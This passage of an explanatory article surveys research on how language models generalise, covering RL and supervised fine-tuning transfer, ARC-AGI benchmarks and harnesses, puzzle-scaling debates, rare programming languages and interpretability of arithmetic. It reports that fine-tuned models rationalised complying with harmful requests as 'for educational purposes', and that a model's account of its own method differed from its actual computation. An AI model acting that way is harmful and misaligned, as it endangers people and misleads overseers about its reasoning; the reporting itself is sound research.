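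Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on the transformative problems, which call for a new method. When the task was finding the rank of a matrix, however, the model solved 70% of these problems before training. Training lowered that accuracy by 30 points, while raising accuracy on the familiar problems by 56 points. Difficulty can't explain the drop, because the model could already solve most of the transformative problems.

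Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They propose that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model chooses each of its existing strategies. Suppose a model tries case analysis on 60% of attempts at some problem, symmetry on 30% and a guess on 10%, and only symmetry works. If training eliminates guessing and keeps the ratio of case analysis to symmetry the same, success rises from 30% to 0.3/0.9, or 33%. If training eliminates everything except case analysis, success falls to zero.

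They compared 16 answers per question from Qwen3-14B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits the theory. But 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy that was missing from the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Those strategies may not have been new to the model, because a strategy it used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers in 44% of cases.

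### From mathematics to other subjects

The largest shift is to another domain. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved similarly elsewhere. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains better than models trained by supervised fine-tuning. Since the models differed in many other ways, the researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, and another was trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks of each type.

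| Benchmarks | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and code | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The published average in the middle row is 60.0 for reinforcement learning, but the four scores listed average 51.0.)

Much of the gain in other reasoning comes from one planning benchmark, ACPBench, where the original model scored only 10.7. Without it, the averages in the middle row are 36.6, 37.5 and 46.2, so supervised fine-tuning barely helped. Some of the losses also look odd. For example, the supervised model scored 2.3% on HaluEval's yes-or-no questions, far below what guessing would give. It probably often failed to answer in the required form, which is a fault but not a loss of reasoning ability.

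The group measure transfer by dividing a model's average percentage gain outside mathematics by its average percentage gain in mathematics. Low starting scores can distort this index. A second supervised copy, trained to imitate shorter solutions, improved by less than five points in mathematics, yet its index for other reasoning tasks was 741.5, compared with 79.6 for the reinforcement learning model. Nearly all of the 741.5 came from ACPBench, where the copy's score rose more than sixfold.

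The ICML 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* revises the earlier explanation after further experiments, attributing the better transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from text it generates itself. This advantage appeared with supervised training as well as reinforcement learning. Training on another model's solutions moves the model further from its usual way of writing, which may disturb abilities unrelated to mathematics.

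On-policy training doesn't guarantee transfer either. Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning on mathematics data from Huan's group to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Both models improved in mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Supervised training on solutions from a larger Qwen model lowered Gemma's scores on everything outside mathematics, while Qwen3-14B-Base improved on some tasks. The solutions were presumably closer to what Qwen3-14B-Base would have written itself.

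*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains used for training and fell by 3.19 points in other domains. Individual results vary widely, giving the gap of about six points a standard error of four points, so these averages are weak evidence of a general rule.

Their controlled experiment is more informative. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from one domain. Training on mathematics also helped with code, but lowered scores on a group of benchmarks that included law, finance and medicine. They attribute this to mathematics and code having similar reasoning patterns. However, the copy trained on knowledge-based questions got worse at them and improved in mathematics, so similarity between domains can't be the whole explanation.

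### Whether supervised training only memorises

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", which refers to supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, comes from experiments on artificial tasks by Chu and colleagues (2025). The comparisons by Huan's group seemed to support it, but Ren, Wang and colleagues found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) that training length can reverse the result.

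Researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass over the data, they saw the usual pattern of large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. They then continued to eight passes. Scores on several benchmarks outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended above their starting point. For example, accuracy rose from 37.5% before training to 55.1% on coding problems, and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions.

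Someone who tested only an early version might have called the model overfitted to mathematics, when it had trained too little. The early version's very long answers, in which it kept returning to unproductive approaches, were a clue that it needed more training. Its answers became shorter as its accuracy recovered. The model did overfit when the group trained it for 16 passes with large steps that never shrank. Its scores then fell on many benchmarks, including mathematics, and its answers grew longer again.

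With the same base model, problems and number of updates, supervised fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning on all five reasoning benchmarks. Results on general tasks were mixed. The two methods used different amounts of computing power, and reinforcement learning depends heavily on how the developer designs the reward, so these results don't establish that supervised fine-tuning generalises better. In the shortest-route experiments, reinforcement learning was more stable over many training passes but never beat the best supervised model. Neither method was consistently better across these experiments.

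After training on the long solutions, Ren's models reasoned better but complied with more harmful requests. They often justified complying, for example by writing that the answer was "for educational purposes". Such passages appeared in 67.3% of responses to harmful requests, compared with 6.3% before training and 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning. The group suspect that the models had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and treated their own refusals as obstacles.

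### Conditions that favour transfer

Training on a wide range of problems helps more than training on many solutions to the same ones. With the number of examples held fixed, Tong and colleagues' models found 94% of routes on new maps after training on one solution per problem, compared with 82% after training on fewer problems with up to 32 solutions each. Including many different places also mattered more than pairing each place with many destinations, though each place needed about four destinations.

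The group found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 examples from one category of mathematics word problems. Accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the examples covered as many different sets of operations as possible. It reached 74% with more problems per set, and 72% with ten solutions per problem. However, the test sets may have been small. The published scores for another category (72.9%, 77.1% and 79.2%) would fit 35, 37 and 38 correct answers out of 48.

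The worked solutions matter as well as the problems. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on four sets of about 20,000 examples. One set came from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, usually by trial and error.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
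| Same solutions without the long reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Countdown contains no science or programming, so the gains in those areas must come from something more general. Ren's group think the model learned procedures such as checking its work and backing out of a failed approach. The gains are good evidence against the idea that supervised training can only store solutions. Training on the human-written solutions, which were often short and sometimes skipped steps, made the model worse at nearly everything, so a study that used only those would have found no transfer.

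The model also has to be capable enough to benefit from the training. When Qwen3 models were trained on the same mathematics data, those with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters improved more the larger they were, while one with 1.7 billion gained little or got worse, even in mathematics. The 1.7-billion-parameter model kept writing long answers without becoming more accurate. It still had over 30,000 times as many parameters as the layers of the default DataAlchemy model, which is another reason not to assume that large models share the DataAlchemy model's failures. Parameter count doesn't explain all the differences, since InternLM2.5-20B gained almost nothing in mathematics from training on Countdown, although it is larger than the Qwen model that gained most.

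Hu and colleagues found that as models got larger, their gains grew faster in the trained domain than outside it, and concluded that size doesn't improve generalisation. Their finding is compatible with Ren's results. If training on mathematics gains a small model 5 points in mathematics and 1 in coding, and gains a larger model 30 and 15, the larger model has transferred more to coding, even though the gap between the two domains has widened from 4 points to 15.

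## Testing large models on tasks designed to be new

Most developers keep the training data of their leading models secret, so outsiders can't check whether a test falls outside that data, but they can invent tasks unlike anything a developer is likely to have trained on. A model may score high on such a task only because it was less new than its inventors believed, or score low because the test was faulty. Several widely reported failures from 2025 and 2026 turned out to be at least partly due to faulty tests.

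### ARC puzzles and the efficiency of learning

The best-known tasks of this type are the ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule, such as keeping only the largest shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, so general knowledge doesn't help.

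ARC is meant to measure how efficiently a system acquires a skill. Suppose two chess programs play equally well, but one learned from a hundred games and the other from ten million. A tournament would rank them as equals, though the first is much better at learning. Each ARC puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, so a system has to work out the rule during the test.

Scores on the first version of ARC-AGI rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had trained on the public puzzles, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. People need about 300 seconds to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the first version. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5%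 on the first version and 95.8% on the second in November 2026.

### Covering a type of puzzle with practice

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a model could get high scores without learning much during the test. A developer asks the model to write new puzzles of the same type and solve them, checks the solutions with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, the model has practised on puzzles similar to nearly all of those in the private test, although it has never seen the test. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes this happened with both versions, "either incidentally or intentionally".

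Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, without prompting, matched two numbers to their correct colours in ARC's colour code. Random guesses among the ten colours would get both right about once in 90 attempts, so Gemini had almost certainly trained on ARC material. But a model could learn the code in ordinary pretraining, since the public puzzles and their colours are on the web, so the match doesn't show that Gemini had practised on enough puzzles to cover the whole type. Stronger evidence would be a fall in scores on puzzles that people find equally hard but that follow unfamiliar kinds of rule.

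### Games without instructions

The foundation changed the format altogether with ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, which consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players, whether people or models, aren't told the goal or what the keys do and have to find out by experimenting. In one game described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the player has to carry a symbol across a map to a matching object, transforming the symbol on the way. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

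The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid similarities to existing video games. They also checked whether one program could solve two games and be at most half as long as two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too alike. Only 25 games are public. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 private games and keeps another 55 for its contest. It deliberately made the private games different from the public ones.

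A model gets a score for each level it completes:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the median number among people who completed the level. A cap slightly above 100% limits the reward for using fewer actions than people. A model that needs twice as many actions as people scores 25%. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as people, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15.

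Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.5%. Because of the squaring and the weights, this isn't the percentage of levels it completed. A model that completed only the first of five levels, with twice as many actions as people, would score 1.7%. But a model that finished every game at the slowest permitted pace would score 4%, so Opus 4.6 must have left most games unfinished.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

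| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra has two scores because the foundation tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. *Results* doesn't state which harness produced each score, so some of the differences between models' scores may come from the harness.

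Some models still do well on the older puzzles and badly on the games. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. This fits the foundation's view that practice can produce a high score on the puzzles without a general ability to learn new rules. But the games also require a model to keep track of hundreds of actions, which could instead explain the low score.

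### The two settings that tripled a score

In July OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly on simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

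OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. Compaction summarises a long history so that the harness doesn't have to cut off the beginning. With both settings on, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI published only the combined effect, so we can't tell how much each setting contributed.

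The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The scores aren't comparable because the first comes from the public games and the second from private ones. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones. It is also unclear which games are harder, because *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public ones as easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

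A better harness can also do part of the model's work. A team at Duke University built one while looking at three of the public games. On a variant of another game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on a further game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that hand-built strategies don't carry over to unseen games. The 97.1% score shows that the model could read the grids and enter moves, so an inability to do either doesn't explain its 0% on the further game.

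Chollet rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided the tester reports the settings and the cost. Retained reasoning meets this standard because it contains no information about the games.

The foundation then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

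| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Each score comes from a single run, so the small differences in the last column may be chance. Raising effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score in the standard harness but made little difference with the memory settings. A likely explanation is that without those settings, the model used much of its reasoning to work out the same game again on each turn. The model had also improved on GPT-5.6, which scored 7.8% in the standard harness.

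Memory limits may also explain some earlier failures. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning in them. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly identified a mirror effect but kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong without settling on anything. ARC Prize saw this as a failure to turn observations into a rule, but a model that loses its reasoning after each action might behave the same way.

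Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It completed the first level of a game using the theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking the targets. It had retained its theory and failed to revise it, which is better evidence of a weakness in the model.

### What the foundation concludes from a full score

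With the memory settings, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation had expected that even models able to finish a game would need many more actions than people. It now calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation.

It does not claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. It said at the launch that a full score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of what people do has neither.

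What happened to the puzzles could also happen to the games. A program can check whether a model has won, so a developer could generate thousands of similar games and train on them. The Astra results don't show whether OpenAI did this. The private games differ from the public ones, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much they differ from its training data.

In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues argued that the reasoning of leading models was still limited by the knowledge their training covered. Astra's score is evidence against a strong version of that claim, because the designers had removed most of the knowledge that could help. Practice on similar games would weaken this evidence, but it could not have supplied the rules of each private game, which Astra had to find during the test.

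### Longer versions of familiar puzzles

A task can also be new only in its length. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made any size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

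The reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini solved small versions of the puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The Apple researchers concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

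Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, found a clear fault in another of the puzzles, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the researchers had counted every failure on those versions against the models. They later dropped the unsolvable versions but pointed out that models already mostly failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

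In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four, but struggled with five pairs in a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves are valid. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

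Lawsen also argued that models ran out of room to write their answers, or stopped early to keep them short. At his estimate of ten tokens per move, a full answer takes about 2,550 tokens for eight disks and about 41,000 for twelve, both within the limit of 64,000. The answer would not fit at thirteen disks, but Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before this. Stopping early doesn't explain the collapse either, since Shojaee's group found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

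When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for a firm result. The models could therefore produce a correct method, but it may have come from their training data, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise. Producing a method also doesn't guarantee that a model can carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake.

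Small errors that add up over many steps could be enough to cause the collapse. A model with a 1% chance of error on each move would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 8% with eight and almost never with ten. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk solution, with the disks labelled in random order to rule out memorised answers. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell along the curve expected from small random errors. These errors need not come from choosing tokens at random, because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when Shojaee's group turned that randomness off.

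Dellibarda Varela's group asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of a single answer doesn't fully explain the failures. But the experiment can't rule out accumulated slips, because one bad move in any batch still ruins the solution.

Later systems have gone much further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models that completed the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Even an error rate of one in a million per move would leave only a 35% chance of finishing without a mistake. The system's success doesn't show that a single model could do the same in one long answer. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) still reports a collapse on nine puzzles, but the models it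 covers include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was over a year old by then.

### Programming in rare languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on familiar programming problems in five languages that people invented as jokes or challenges. Brainfuck has only eight commands, Whitespace is written in spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program reads like a play. GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, lists about 340 times as many projects for Python as for Brainfuck, and over 60,000 times as many as for Shakespeare. Developers have little reason to train models on any of the five languages.

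The 80 problems range from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. No model solved more than about 11% in any of the rare languages, even with the documentation in the prompt, several attempts and error messages. Showing the models three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

The Python scores show that the models knew how to solve the problems, but not that unfamiliarity made the other languages hard. Brainfuck would be awkward even for someone who had used it for years. The models also had to write a whole program without seeing it run in two of the five set-ups, and had at most five rounds of feedback in the other three.

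Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave models a workspace and an interpreter (a program that runs the code). With these, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems in four of the five languages. The researchers left out the fifth because its interpreter was slow. In Whitespace, the model's score rose from 0% to 100%. Comparing the two studies shows how much each kind of help contributed in Brainfuck.

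| What GPT-5.4 could do | Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Write one program from the documentation | 2 |
| Revise it up to five times after seeing the errors | 5 |
| Test its code freely, but write all the Brainfuck itself | 29 |
| Test its code freely and write programs that generate Brainfuck | 79 |

The last row reflects a strategy that nobody had suggested to the model. It wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck program, so it could use named variables and reusable functions. Claude Opus 4.6 did this too. On one problem, it first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test.

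The models had to learn the unfamiliar language's rules well enough to generate working code, even though they arguably avoided the language. A good programmer would also turn a strange problem into a familiar one. The 29 problems in the third row are the better measure of how well GPT-5.4 could write Brainfuck directly.

The new results also weaken the evidence that models do worse in rarer programming languages. Brainfuck is the most common of these languages on GitHub, yet all six models in the second study did better in Whitespace. A language's design seems to matter more than how often a model has seen it.

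The six models had similar scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark with many faulty tests, but very different scores in the rare languages. Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 11.3% in the rare languages, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.6% and 86.9%. Someone choosing a model for a company's private programming language would learn little from the SWE-bench Verified scores.

### Telling a lack of ability from a fault in the test

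A single success under fair conditions shows that a model's earlier failure did not come from a lack of ability. A failure cannot prove inability as directly, because the model might still succeed if the test were set up differently. The evidence for inability gets stronger as the tester rules out other causes of the failure.

The easiest check is to have a person or an ordinary program solve every task in exactly the form the model receives. This would have exposed the impossible River Crossing puzzles before anyone counted them as failures. The next easiest is to find the first mistake in the model's answer. A length limit can't explain a wrong move early in a short answer, but it may well explain an answer that is correct until it breaks off.

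Testers can change the harness in ways that add no information about the tasks, such as letting the model keep its earlier reasoning or run its code. If the score rises sharply, the original test was measuring something besides the intended ability. A lack of ability becomes the better explanation if the same change helps other models but not this one.

Sharma and colleagues then gave weaker models help taken from the stronger models' work. Written advice to generate the code from Python barely changed the results. Next they supplied a library of Python functions for building Brainfuck programs, without any solved problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 12 problems to 64, so it had lacked the means to carry out the strategy. Claude Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7, and its low score is hard to blame on the test, since it had the same library and could test its code as often as it liked. Sonnet's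 64 can't count as its own score, however, because the library handled some of the hardest parts of the task.

### Making the comparison with people fair

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 with the claim that people could solve 100% of the games while leading models scored below 1%. After reading the whole paper, momom2 wrote on LessWrong that this was "basically p-hacking", which means choosing an analysis for the result it gives. Whatever the intention, the two figures measure different things. A game counts as solvable if at least two of about ten people finished it, whereas a model's score depends on how many actions it used.

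ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts by people at the public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the scale used for models. GPT-5.6 scored 38.3% on the public games, fairly close to that estimate, while models in March were still far below it.

The standard for each level is also higher than an average person's performance, because it leaves out everyone who failed. Suppose three of ten people complete a level, in 20, 40 and 60 actions. The median is 40, although most players never finished. When Astra beats this standard, it does better than the typical successful player.

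A fair comparison between models and people also needs similar conditions. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so deleting a model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage that no human tester had. Letting it run code gives it an advantage. In a separate trial, Astra used code to build maps and search for routes, and the foundation warns against comparing those results with people's because the testers had no such tools.

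Time and money are harder to equalise. Testers had about 20 minutes per game and cost the foundation about $13 per attempt, plus a $5 bonus for each success. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason between moves for as long as its budget allows. Measured by actions, Astra learned the games more efficiently than people did, but at September 2026 prices a person was much cheaper.

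The other tests offer even less basis for comparing models with people, since neither *The Illusion of Thinking* nor EsoLang-Bench gives human scores among its main results. Few people could write out 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves without an error, or produce a working Brainfuck program from the manual without running it. Finding out whether a model falls short of people on these tasks would require giving both the same problems, tools and chances to correct mistakes.

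## Examining the procedure inside the model

Two models with the same score may compute their answers differently, as the two car park models did. Researchers can look for a problem that such models answer differently, and if they have a model's parameters, they can also study its computation directly. They look at the intermediate numbers the network calculates on the way to an answer, change some of them and see how the answer changes. This research, called mechanistic interpretability, has gone furthest with very small networks.

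### A network that generalised late

Modular addition wraps around to zero at a fixed number, the modulus, so 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12, as on a clock. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small Transformers to fill in missing entries in tables for modular arithmetic and similar operations. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs did not show that 4 comes after 3.

In the best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97 and the network trained on half the table. It got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely rose above guessing for about 100,000 steps and took almost a million to become nearly perfect. The researchers named this late generalisation grokking. The held-out loss had risen for most of the first 100,000 steps, so anyone who stopped the run then would have been right to call the network overfitted.

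Longer training doesn't always lead to generalisation. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network only memorised, even with 95% of the table to learn from. For the operations on which it did generalise, more data shortened the delay. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other settings.

### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how such a network adds. Their main network had one layer and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. The method is easier to follow with a modulus of 7, where 5 + 4 is 2.

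1. The network places the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, 51.4° apart. That puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. It represents each position by its cosine and sine, which are (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4.
2. It adds the two angles without ever calculating them, by using the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The result is (−0.22, 0.97), which is the position of 2. A full turn brings a point back to where it started, so the network doesn't have to subtract 7.
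3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the result. The right answer scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62.
4. It does the same on other circles, where consecutive numbers are two or three times as far apart, and adds up the scores.

| Possible answer | 51.4° apart | 102.9° apart | 154.3° apart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
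| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With a modulus of 113, the best wrong answer on any single circle scores 0.998. One circle therefore barely separates it from the right answer, and the network used five.

The network's numbers could resemble sine waves by coincidence, so Nanda's group tested the explanation by removing parts of the computation. The loss clearly increased when they removed any of the five circles from the output, but fell by 70% when they removed everything else, which suggests that the rest was left over from memorisation.

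The group then looked for the same circles earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes over the data, the network only memorised. The rotation method developed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the held-out loss hardly changed. That loss fell only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the stored answers. For thousands of passes, the network had therefore learned much of a general method without this showing in its test results. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly divides such a network into two circuits, or parts that each carry out a particular computation, one of which memorises while the other generalises. Weight decay favours the generalising circuit because that circuit needs smaller parameters. Nanda's networks never generalised without weight decay or another form of regularisation, although the network that Power's group trained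 on division did generalise without weight decay.

Grokking is generalisation in the technical sense, because the held-out pairs come from the same table as the training pairs. A perfect score on the table does not show which method a network uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition.

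### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, and their methods are harder to identify. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, including Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on short problems such as 226 − 68. They used activation patching, in which they ran a model on one problem, replaced the output of one of its parts with that part's output on another problem, and measured how much the answers' probabilities changed. In the 8-billion-parameter model, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to produce the right answers. A neuron is a small unit that computes a single number, and it is active when that number is large.

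Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it made numbers in that range more likely. Others responded to features such as an even first number. Each pattern leaves many answers possible, but several together can leave just one. If one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours 140 to 165 and a third favours numbers ending in 8, only 158 fits all three. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorising answers and following a general algorithm.

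In a test, switching off all the neurons that followed a given rule lowered accuracy on problems to which the rule applied by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. Accuracy usually fell less on other problems. The model had more relevant rules, on average, for problems it got wrong than for those it got right, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support.

The researchers defined the types of rule themselves, and 91% of the important neurons matched at least one. They counted a match when a neuron's strongest responses overlapped enough with the problems a rule covered. Many neurons therefore fit their rule only roughly. Llama 3 reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token, which makes it hard for the model to add digit by digit, as children learn to. Nikankin's group acknowledge that models reading one digit at a time may work differently.

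### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. One neuron in a large model often has several unrelated functions, so they trained a replacement model that imitates the original using more interpretable units called features. They traced how the features affected one another, then checked the main steps by intervening in the original model.

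Lindsey's group found that the model uses two paths to add 36 and 59. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature for "6 plus 9" leads to an answer ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's descriptions of addition, so its answer was not evidence of its own method. Steps that a model writes before answering can be more informative because they affect what it writes next, but the group found cases where these also differed from the internal computation.

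The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a measurement had begun at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was 45. It also helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

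The same technique can help distinguish recall from reasoning. A model that names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas could have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. When researchers replaced the model's features for Texas with features for California, it answered Sacramento. The model was therefore using the state as an intermediate step, although a direct link from Dallas to Austin was also active.

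Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published successful cases. These cases show that such mechanisms exist in the model, but not how often it uses them.

### One adding mechanism for several tasks

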